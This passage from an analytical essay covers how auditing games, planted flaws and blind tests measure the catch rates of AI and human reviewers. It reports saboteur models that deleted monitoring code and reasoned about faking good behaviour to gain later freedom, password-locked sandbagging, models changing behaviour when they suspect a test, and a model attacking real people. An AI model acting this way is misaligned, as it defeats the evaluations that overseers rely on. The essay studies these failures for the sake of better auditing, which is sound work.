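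The saboteurs were hard to spot from average scores partly because the benign models misbehaved too. All five test models had more erratic faults than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released. If the automated agent had compared them with the released model, it would have flagged all three saboteurs without help. But it would also have flagged the two benign models, whose scores were much higher than the released model's, and someone would have had to read the transcripts to rule out those false alarms.

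Catching three saboteurs out of three rules out only catch rates below 37%, by the small-sample calculation given earlier. Even that bound assumes independent trials, and these saboteurs had the same parent model, overlapping training data and the same target. Clearing two benign models out of two is weaker evidence still, since an auditor who wrongly flags 77% of benign models would clear two in a row about 5% of the time.

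The result is still better than luck. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. Bowman also found transcripts that justified the verdicts. Treutlein and colleagues draw the suitably narrow conclusion that their audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

Bowman also knew what kind of behaviour to look for, which helps a great deal. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of similar models in which only one model had learned a harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify that model. For language models, effective methods needed some hint about the kind of input on which the behaviour appeared, and an auditor of a real model has no organiser to provide one.

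### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Tests with one hidden objective or three saboteurs cover too few kinds of behaviour to give a general catch rate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an automated agent Anthropic used to assess Claude 4 found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. That is a catch rate of 70%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%.

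AuditBench has 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praise that the model gives only to Anthropic researchers. The researchers planted each behaviour in four models, one for every combination of the two planting methods and the two kinds of concealment training, for a total of 56 models.

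The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target until the auditor itself had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted ten guesses. Another language model scored the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every target and every set of tools.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
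|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The helper model wrote many different prompts for each technique and gave the agent all the results. Without the helper, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. The agent often did not use them, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

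The helper was most useful when a behaviour depended on who was asking. One model praised only Anthropic researchers, and the agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat because it had no reason to pose as one. When the target had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed that clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

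Other tools helped less or did harm. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools for examining internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. Steering towards honesty made targets admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent spent its time on false leads. Petri's transcripts had a similar effect. Its standard instructions focus on opportunities for serious sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve, and agents that read its summaries questioned the target only about a third as often.

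The agent could also have the evidence and fail to understand it. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call the general problem a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool brings up useful evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. More capable agents may narrow the gap.

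The 35.5% average combines success rates that varied widely by behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. On one version of a model that argued against AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs.

The number of runs also makes the average look more precise than it is. Each set of tools had 896 runs, and if these were independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points. But an organiser who wants to know how the agent would do on a new behaviour has a sample of only 14 behaviours. If success rates across behaviours have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, the standard error is about 8 points. Running each model another hundred times would hardly reduce that error.

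### A game that the auditors lost

Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. A model that did this on tests of dangerous abilities could lead its developer to release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic.

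One team of three or four people trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers prove that these models still had the ability. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a second team of three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win outright, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, with evidence a referee could follow.

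The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to do some training. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, because its scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single correct example. But the scores of benign models sometimes rose as well, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

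In the saboteur audit, by contrast, one person needed two hours. The saboteurs' makers had not trained them to avoid detection, while the sandbagging team had built all five of its models to defeat the auditors. Sandbagging is also harder to detect. A deleted monitoring function is incriminating by itself, but a deliberately wrong answer to a hard question looks like an ordinary mistake, so auditors have to infer intent from a pattern of answers.

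Taylor and colleagues examined more methods after the game and found some promising. They caution that this is weak evidence the auditors could have won, because anyone who knows the answer can find a method that leads to it. They also decline to calculate a detection rate from ten models (five of them from a practice game) and one team of auditors.

### Success, catch rate and false alarms

The results of these games can sound comparable even when they measure different things. "Three of four teams succeeded" describes how often auditors found the behaviour planted in a single model. Estimating a catch rate requires testing auditors on many planted behaviours, and estimating a false-alarm rate requires including models with no planted behaviour.

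| Exercise | Success on one model | Planted models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, four teams | 3 of 4 teams | Only one planted | None in the game |
| Saboteur audit, with Bowman | One attempt at each | 3 of 3, all saboteurs | 0 of 2 |
| AuditBench, ordinary chat | Up to about 94% of runs | 35.5% of runs, over 14 behaviours | None in the benchmark |
| Sandbagging game, before training | One attempt at each | 1 of 2, both sandbaggers | 3 of 3 |

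Adding more teams to the four in the hidden-objective game would give a better estimate of how hard that model is to audit, but it would not show how well auditors would do on a model with a different objective. The saboteur audit is similarly limited, because its three planted models all had the same broad kind of behaviour.

A catch rate without a false-alarm rate can also mislead, because an auditor who flags every model catches all the bad ones. AuditBench has no clean models, and a run counts as a success even if only one of its ten guesses is right. The researchers also left the original Llama's quirks in place, so some of the "wrong" guesses may describe faults that nobody planted. This matters little for choosing between tools, but a developer deciding whether to delay a release would have to investigate all ten guesses.

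False alarms matter most when bad models are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden behaviour, and auditors catch 90% of those but also flag 20% of the clean ones. They flag 45 bad models and 190 clean ones, so only 19% of the flagged models are bad. Developers who see that four in five alarms are false may begin to ignore them.

The sandbagging auditors' three false alarms in three are a warning, but the rate isn't typical, because the other team had designed the clean models to look guilty. The clean models in the saboteur audit may also have been unusually suspicious-looking. One gave a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor, which Bowman would have followed up in a real audit. An organiser would need a good number of clean models with an ordinary amount of odd behaviour to measure a useful false-alarm rate.

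### Whether planted behaviours are too crude

Nobody is known to train a model for release so that it will sabotage its own developer. An unwanted behaviour in a released model is more likely to be a side effect of training for something else. Such a behaviour might be spread more widely through the model than a planted one and more closely tied to the model's other abilities, so success in an auditing game might not carry over to finding it.

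The researchers who run the games concede much of this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who found that training on a narrow topic left traces in a model's internal activity that auditors could read. Accidental behaviours may leave no such traces. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that some of the incriminating statements came from techniques that may work only on models trained the way theirs were. They say this probably didn't decide the outcome, because Bowman also found explicit sabotage by every saboteur. Their saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice.

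In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than accidental ones, because a model would rarely have been thoroughly trained not to admit an accidental behaviour. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models underperformed without writing any reasoning that an auditor could read. A model that came to sandbag through its own reasoning might reveal this in what it writes, although it might also resist attempts to bring out its full ability.

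AuditBench gives an idea of how much the training method matters. Averaged over all the sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stricter concealment training. Both groups have the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues respond to the objection by recommending that researchers test tools on many kinds of planted-behaviour model, since nobody knows which kind is most like a future model with a real problem.

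Planting several kinds of behaviour gives a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose an audit of a new model finds four unplanned behaviours. If the auditor catches 51.3% of such behaviours, the model has about 8 and the audit missed about 4. If the rate is 22.2%, the model has about 18 and the audit missed about 14. The true number could lie outside this range, because accidental behaviours may be easier or harder to find than any of the planted ones.

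There is some evidence that the same tools also find unplanned behaviours. The Anthropic agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also reported some that nobody had planted, including the "spiritual bliss" state that the company described in its report on Claude 4. This shows that the agent can find real behaviours, but without a complete list of them, no one can calculate a catch rate to compare with the 70%.

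### Models that suspect a test

Unlike ordinary programs, language models often recognise a test and may then act differently. In UK AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, the think tank IAPS reports in *Evaluation Awareness*. An auditor who looked only for open remarks about testing would have concluded that the model rarely suspected a test.

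More recent models appear to act on their suspicions more often. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used interpretability tools to search each audit transcript for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, these signs were linked to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reports these figures with little or no estimate of how such suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

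Evidence is mixed on how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that made cheating easy, and the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but if the effect is real, an audit that the model recognised would detect only about a fifth of its usual cheating.

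OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a different setting. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar situations in real use, such as running into a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was about made it do substantially better if the description was correct and substantially worse if it was wrong. So a model's guess about the purpose of a test may affect its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested, and an audit could make a model look worse than it is as well as better.

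Catch rates for planted behaviours could be especially misleading if models suspect they are being tested. A model that has learned a behaviour from thousands of examples may show it even when it suspects a test. If a model with a real version of the same behaviour held back whenever it suspected a test, auditors would catch the planted version often but the real one rarely.

How badly this would affect an audit depends on how cautious the model is. Suppose a model would sabotage 1% of tasks if it thought they were all real. An audit of 2,100 transcripts would then contain about 21 cases. If the model recognises 80% of the tasks as tests and behaves well in those, about four cases remain, and the chance of at least one is over 98%. A careful reader could still find the sabotage. But a model that sabotages only when it is certain the work is real would leave none in the transcripts.

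Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and name saboteurs that notice tests as a subject for future work. One of their transcripts already shows part of the problem. An employee demands that a saboteur release another model without authorisation. In its reasoning, the saboteur considers whether the request is a test and notes that refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refuses, so its actions in that transcript look exemplary. The auditor could tell something was wrong because the reasoning also mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

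That kind of evidence may be getting harder to obtain. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on UK AISI's tests of models before release. Monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it plans its actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

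In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence, because a safe model and a cautious saboteur would both behave well.

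## How knowing about the test changes reviewers

Mills's method assumes that planting flaws does not change how people review. Whether that is true depends partly on what the reviewers know.

| What the reviewer knows | Example | What the catch rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any test | Linux maintainers who received flawed patches in 2020 | Ordinary reviewing |
| Tests sometimes occur | Airport screeners whose machines show fictional threats | Reviewing when any item might be a test |
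| This item is a test | An analyst doing an announced proficiency test | What the reviewer can do when watched |
| What the organiser planted | A tester who has seen the list of planted bugs | Whether the reviewer can confirm a known flaw |

A reviewer who knows that tests sometimes occur may guess partway through that a document is a test, for example after finding three errors in the same style. A language model may similarly guess that it is being evaluated. Planting flaws can also change the behaviour of reviewers who suspect nothing, because it makes flaws more common.

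### Rare flaws and the threshold for reporting

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it with a simulated baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

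Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss more flaws. It assumes that each item raises some level of suspicion, which is higher on average for flawed items than for sound ones, and that the reviewer reports every item above some threshold. Flawed and sound items may have become harder to tell apart (lower sensitivity), or the reviewer may need more suspicion before reporting anything (a higher threshold). A higher threshold also reduces false alarms.

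Write H for the share of flawed items that the reviewer reports and F for the share of sound items reported by mistake. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who reports 84% of flawed items and 16% of sound ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A second reviewer who reports 50% of flawed items and about 2% of sound ones has the same d′ but a c of 1. Both are equally good at telling flawed items from sound ones, but the first misses 16% of the flaws and the second misses half.

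*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare raised the threshold for reporting one by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval about 1.5 to 2.1) but barely changed sensitivity. The shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

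People who look for rare targets apply a higher threshold and also search less. They give up sooner when they find nothing, as *How one block of trials influences the next* notes, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer of the objects in each image.

Reviewers' minds may also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect.

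Inattention can look like a higher threshold in the statistics, so a measured shift in threshold doesn't rule out a drop in diligence. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 starts passing a third of the items without examining them. H falls from 84% to 56% and F from 16% to 11%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.4 and a c of 0.55, although the reviewer applied the same standard to every item they did examine.

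### Trained staff

Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session. The last two columns come from applying the formulas to the published error rates.

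| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable. The change in threshold alone would have cut misses from 30% to 17% and raised false alarms to 34%. The rest of the improvement came from higher sensitivity, though this split is rough because there were only 50 cancers.

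Another difference between the two settings was that the radiologists believed they were reading a real patient's images in the clinic but knew that every case was a test in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because people should try harder for real patients. That is plausible, but some people also concentrate harder when they know somebody will mark their answers. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of rarity.

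Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the studies they combined, but feedback mattered more. Rarity raised people's threshold further when they learned after each item whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there had been nothing to find. They also describe an experiment on recognising cancerous blood cells in which rarity raised the threshold of both experts and novices, but only when they got feedback. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts showed the usual effect and novices showed the reverse, although the difference between the groups was barely significant.

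Reviewers of safety cases and risk reports seldom learn what they missed, so the effect may be weaker for them than in many laboratory studies. All this evidence also comes from people looking at images. Someone reading a long argument has to follow it as well as search it for flaws, and may respond differently when flaws are rare.

### When planting makes flaws common

Suppose a risk report makes 500 claims, of which 5 are wrong. If an organiser plants errors in 20 of the correct ones, the share of wrong claims rises from 1% to 5%. A reviewer who keeps finding errors has good reason to read more suspiciously, even without knowing why there are so many.

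Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tried to use this effect to improve cancer screening. In one condition, two people independently searched each image for a target that appeared in 4% of images, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, only one person searched each image at first, but the researchers added images with targets to raise the overall share to 44%. They told the searchers about the added images because they assumed a real clinic could not deceive its staff.

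Chen and Howe left the added images out of their scoring, so their results show how planting affects the search for targets that nobody planted. Hits and false alarms both rose, and sensitivity stayed about the same. In the first of two experiments, searchers also took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, up from 13.5. This looks like greater diligence, but searchers in the planted condition also got feedback on the additions and had no partner. Only 13 people completed both conditions in each experiment.

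Going by the radiologists' figures, a reviewer who catches 88% of flaws during a test might catch only 70% in later reviews, where flaws are rare. If the reviewer finds 14 flaws in those later reviews, an organiser who applies the test's catch rate will divide 14 by 0.88 and conclude that about 2 were missed, when the true number is about 6.

Planting flaws can also distort the estimate of what reviewers miss during the test itself, if it makes them more alert to some flaws than to others. Chen and Howe describe earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people found a rare tool more often if other tools appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people detect a gun that appeared in 1%. Similarly, planting 20 arithmetic slips may lead a reviewer to check every sum without making them any better at noticing a missing hazard.

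Where the organiser puts the flaws matters for a similar reason. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which is less favourable about the tools than Chen and Howe are, concludes that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried made people find more rare targets. In that remedy, people did 1,000 searches in which 2% of images had a target, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 searches in which half did, and got feedback during the bursts. They were then no more likely to miss a rare target than a common one, but they raised more false alarms. The benefit of such a burst wears off within a few dozen searches. If the same happens with documents, packing 20 flaws into one chapter would make a reviewer more alert in that chapter but little more alert in the rest of the document.

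The obvious precaution is to plant flaws slowly, as Evans and colleagues did, but that produces little data on each reviewer. They planted 50 cancers, fewer than four per radiologist. At that pace, it would take about twelve years to show one radiologist 59 planted cancers, the minimum for establishing a catch rate of 95%.

### Two inspectors in a row

When factories inspected the same goods more than once, inspectors at each later stage caught a smaller share of the remaining defects. Industrial engineers call this version of the prevalence effect the fault rate effect. Colin Drury and colleagues analysed it in *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), using signal detection theory to model each inspector.

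An inspector who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should reject an item when the evidence for a defect, expressed as a ratio of probabilities, exceeds

(share of good items ÷ share of defective items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are defective, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and every inspector has a d′ of 2. The ratio for the first inspector is 9 × 1/9, or 1. Rejected items leave the batch, so the next inspector gets far fewer defects and needs evidence more than five times as strong to reject an item. The table assumes that inspectors know how common defects are at their own stage and that the remaining defects are no harder to see than those already removed.

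| Inspector | Defective items received | Share defective | Catch rate | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 84% | 16% |
| Second | 16 of 773 | 2.1% | 57% | 3% |
| Third | 7 of 739 | 0.9% | 41% | 1% |

The catch rate falls by half although all three inspectors are equally skilled and careful. In practice it would probably fall further, because the defects that get past an inspector tend to be harder to find. A low catch rate at a later stage is therefore weak evidence that the inspector there made little effort. Whether people also try less because somebody else checks the same work is a separate question.

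The second inspector is still worth having, because two inspectors catch 93 of the 100 defects in this example and one catches 84. Drury and colleagues also concluded that two are better than one, and found that different ways of combining the two judgements changed the whole system's performance by only 5% to 10%.

If successive reviewers receive the same uncorrected draft, the later one has as many flaws to find as the earlier one did. But a later reviewer who assumes that most of the flaws have already been fixed may set as high a threshold for reporting a flaw as if they had been.

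### Fictional threats at airports

Airport security has planted targets in routine work for more than two decades. Threat image projection inserts an image of a gun or another weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that when the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce the technique, officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent. The system would also record how screeners responded.

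Those two purposes interfere with each other. If the fictional threats make screeners more careful, the record overstates how well they would do without the threats. This does little harm as long as the airport never turns the system off, because screeners then always know that any bag might contain a fictional threat, and the record shows their normal performance. The same would be true of a review team that accepted planted flaws as a permanent part of its work. A one-off exercise cannot measure normal performance this way, because reviewers go back to expecting no tests when it ends.

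Under permanent testing, screeners might come to treat every gun they see as a test. If one bag in 100 had a fictional threat and one in 100,000 had a real weapon, a screener who saw a gun would be looking at a test about 999 times in 1,000. Airports deal with this by telling screeners at once whether a bag had a fictional threat. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe messages that appear when a screener catches a fictional threat, misses one, or raises an alarm on a bag that had none. After the third message, the screener knows that the threat may be real.

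The feedback also affects how screeners judge later bags. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, but airport screeners get feedback mostly when the image contained a threat, which probably leads them to expect more threats. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammogram experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses reversed the usual reluctance and made them too ready to report targets.

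### Announced and blind tests in laboratories

Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their examiners regularly. Most use only tests that examiners know are tests, according to *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*. An announced sample might go to the best analyst, or get a second look that ordinary samples do not get. Special treatment of test samples is also a problem in clinical laboratories.

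A blind test is disguised as ordinary work, so examiners have no reason to behave differently unless they recognise it as a test. It can cover everything from the receipt of the evidence to the final report. *Double Blind System Testing*, a framework from ANZPAA, an Australian and New Zealand policing agency, calls such tests logistically challenging but recommends them for estimating error rates that apply to real casework.

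The Houston Forensic Science Center has published the most extensive figures on blind testing. Its case managers act as intermediaries between requesters and analysts, so they can submit an invented case without the analyst meeting the supposed requester. *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* treats this arrangement as a precondition for blind testing and describes Houston's programme in six disciplines. In one tally, the laboratory had completed 901 blind cases, all satisfactorily, and analysts had recognised 51 (5.7%) as tests.

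As in any search for flaws, that figure would mean more next to the share of real cases that analysts took for tests. If they also suspected 5.7% of real cases, they were only guessing. If they never suspected a real case, they had some way of spotting the invented ones, perhaps from paperwork, and may have suspected other invented cases without saying so.

At the Netherlands Forensic Institute, outsiders prepared 21 firearms tests and submitted them as real cases. Examiners could not tell 18 of them from casework, and all 50 of their conclusions supported the truth. One test can produce several conclusions, so the 50 are not independent trials. If we count each test once, a perfect score on 21 is compatible with an error rate of up to 13%.

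Neither programme shows how much blinding changed the examiners' performance. Measuring that would require giving the same examiners announced and blind tests of equal difficulty, with a very large number of cases because they made almost no errors in either.

### The Linux patches

Every example so far involved volunteers or staff whose employers had arranged the tests. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested people who had not agreed to take part. They wanted to know whether an attacker could get flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system, through patches (proposed code changes) that appeared to fix small problems. They used two false names to send four patches to Linux maintainers, the developers who review such changes.

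Kangjie Lu, one of the researchers, later confirmed the findings of an investigation by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. According to the board's report, reproduced in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Lu, 2021), maintainers rejected three flawed patches and accepted the fourth. The researchers had meant to plant a flaw in that one too, but they misunderstood how that part of the system worked and submitted a correct patch.

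Even if nobody had objected, the experiment planted too few flaws, only three, to produce a useful catch rate. It is also unclear whether reviewers noticed all three. The board concluded that its review process had worked as intended, but IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the researchers' paper, found that maintainers had rejected the patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the bugs.

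Other evidence suggests that ordinary review missed many flaws. In April 2021 the same group sent a new set of poor patches. Maintainers suspected another trick, stopped accepting the university's contributions, and rechecked 435 earlier changes. They found 349 correct. Another 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and 25 had been wrong but other developers had already fixed them. None of these 64 flaws had been planted, and all had passed review. Given a perfect score on three planted flaws, the seeding formula would have estimated that maintainers missed none.

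The episode took up a lot of the maintainers' time. One had tried to teach the supposed beginner, who already knew the patch was flawed, how to correct it. The board described reviewers' time as the scarcest resource. After the deception came out, maintainers also could not tell which of the university's hundreds of earlier contributions to trust.

The researchers argued in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that asking for consent would have ruined the test, because maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". This is a fair worry if consent is sought the week before. But the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had all given written consent, did not recognise the planted cases, and still missed 30% of the cancers. They might have missed even more if they hadn't been asked, but consent clearly didn't make them alert enough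 to spoil the measurement.

IEEE S&P criticised the deception, the failure to tell the maintainers afterwards, and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. It judged that an experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as good scientifically, with much less potential for harm. The university's ethics board had ruled that the work was not human subjects research, but the conference found that the researchers had given the board too little detail. The conference also admitted that it had made a mistake by asking for that ruling only after accepting the paper. One of the paper's four reviewers had briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up.

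The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require explicit agreement from the individual developers involved in any experiment on their behaviour. People who send in patches can assume that developers consent to receiving good-faith contributions, but not deliberately flawed ones.

### Consent, a sealed register and removal

An organiser can get general consent well before any test. Reviewers might agree to receive some documents with planted errors over the next year. They should know who will see their results and whether a poor score could affect their pay or job, but they do not need to know which documents contain errors or how many there are. Some may decline, and if those are the less confident reviewers, the measured catch rate will overstate the whole group's.

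Before the review starts, the organiser should list every planted flaw, with its location, original wording and altered wording, and give the list to somebody who is not involved. This settles later arguments about which of the flaws the reviewers found were planted. It also stops the organiser from quietly dropping a planted flaw that turned out to be too hard to find, or that turned out not to be a flaw, like the fourth Linux patch.

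Somebody outside the review should be able to open the register and stop the exercise. A reviewer who finds what looks like a fatal error in a safety case may tell the board, delay a release or call a regulator, and a planted error must not cause any of these. At Houston, the case managers would be natural choices for this role. Evans and colleagues built a similar stop into their procedure. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case immediately learned that the patient was not real.

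Telling reviewers that an error was planted as soon as they catch it works less well for documents than for mammograms. A reviewer who learns that one error in a report was planted will look for others in the same report, whereas a radiologist who learns that one mammogram was a test knows nothing new about the next. The organiser should therefore wait until the reviewer has finished before revealing the planted error, unless the reviewer is about to act on it outside the review.

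Planted flaws are easiest to remove if they exist only in a copy that nobody can release. A second person can then compare that copy with the original and confirm that every difference is in the register. Someone also has to correct the real flaws in the original by hand. Planted errors can survive in reviewers' notes, quotations and reports that build on the review, so the organiser has to tell the reviewers about them before the reviewers publish anything. The Linux researchers' fourth patch stayed in the code for about eight months before a maintainer asked for its removal because of the false name. The patch did no damage, but only because the attempt to plant a flaw had failed.

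Each of these protections could weaken the blinding. Reviewers learn that tests occur when they consent, they can watch the named person who has power to stop the exercise, and after one debriefing they know what the next test might look like. The organiser can at least measure how much the blinding has weakened. Before the debriefing, reviewers can mark the passages they believe were planted, and the organiser can check whether they suspected planted flaws more often than real ones.

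## Whether reviewers try less when someone else also checks

Two radiologists often read the same mammogram, and two nurses may work out the same dose, so that one can catch what the other misses. But knowing about the double check might make both less careful. Evidence of this effect, called social loafing, goes back to a rope-pulling experiment that Ringelmann reported in 1913. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, recounts that people pulled 7% less hard in pairs than they could alone, and 51% less hard in groups of eight. Some of that loss could have come from people pulling at different moments, but Ingham and colleagues later found that people also pulled less hard when they were alone and believed that others were pulling too.

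In experiments, whether reviewers try less depends on when they check relative to others. Researchers have repeatedly found that people try less when they check the same thing at the same time, and sometimes that later reviewers try less when they can see what the earlier one found. The evidence so far suggests that earlier reviewers who know another check will follow try just as hard, or even slightly harder.

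### The argument for reduced effort

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking carefully costs a reviewer time and effort.
2. A second check makes each reviewer's effort matter less to the result.
3. When two people check the same material, it is hard to trace a miss to either of them.
4. Reviewers who know about the second check therefore make less effort.

The premise about cost is usually true, although some people enjoy the work or hope to learn from it.

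A second check can greatly reduce the effect of a reviewer's extra work. Suppose another day's reading would raise a reviewer's chance of catching a serious error by 10 percentage points. If nobody else is checking, the extra day lowers the chance that the error gets through by 10 points. If a colleague has an independent 80% chance of catching the same error, the extra day lowers the chance that it gets through by only 2 points, because the colleague would have caught it four times in five anyway. If the colleague catches only 20% of errors, the reduction is 8 points. The reviewer's effort therefore depends on how good they believe the colleague to be.

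The premise about tracing misses is the weakest, because a later check can make them easier to trace. If the later reviewer sees the earlier one's list, every flaw that only the later reviewer finds is plainly one that the earlier reviewer missed. Let V be what it is worth to the earlier reviewer to stop a flaw from getting through, B the personal cost of being shown to have missed it, and q the later reviewer's catch rate. Catching a flaw is worth V to someone who works alone. To someone who expects a later check, it is worth

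V × (1 − q) + B × q

If the earlier reviewer misses a flaw, the later reviewer also misses it with probability 1 − q, and catches it and embarrasses the earlier reviewer with probability q. If V is 10, q is 80% and nobody compares the lists, then B, the earlier reviewer's loss from being exposed, is zero and a catch is worth 2. A catch is worth 6 if B is 5, and 11.6 if B is 12, which is more than it would be worth to someone working alone. A later check can therefore reduce the earlier reviewer's effort or increase it, depending on B.

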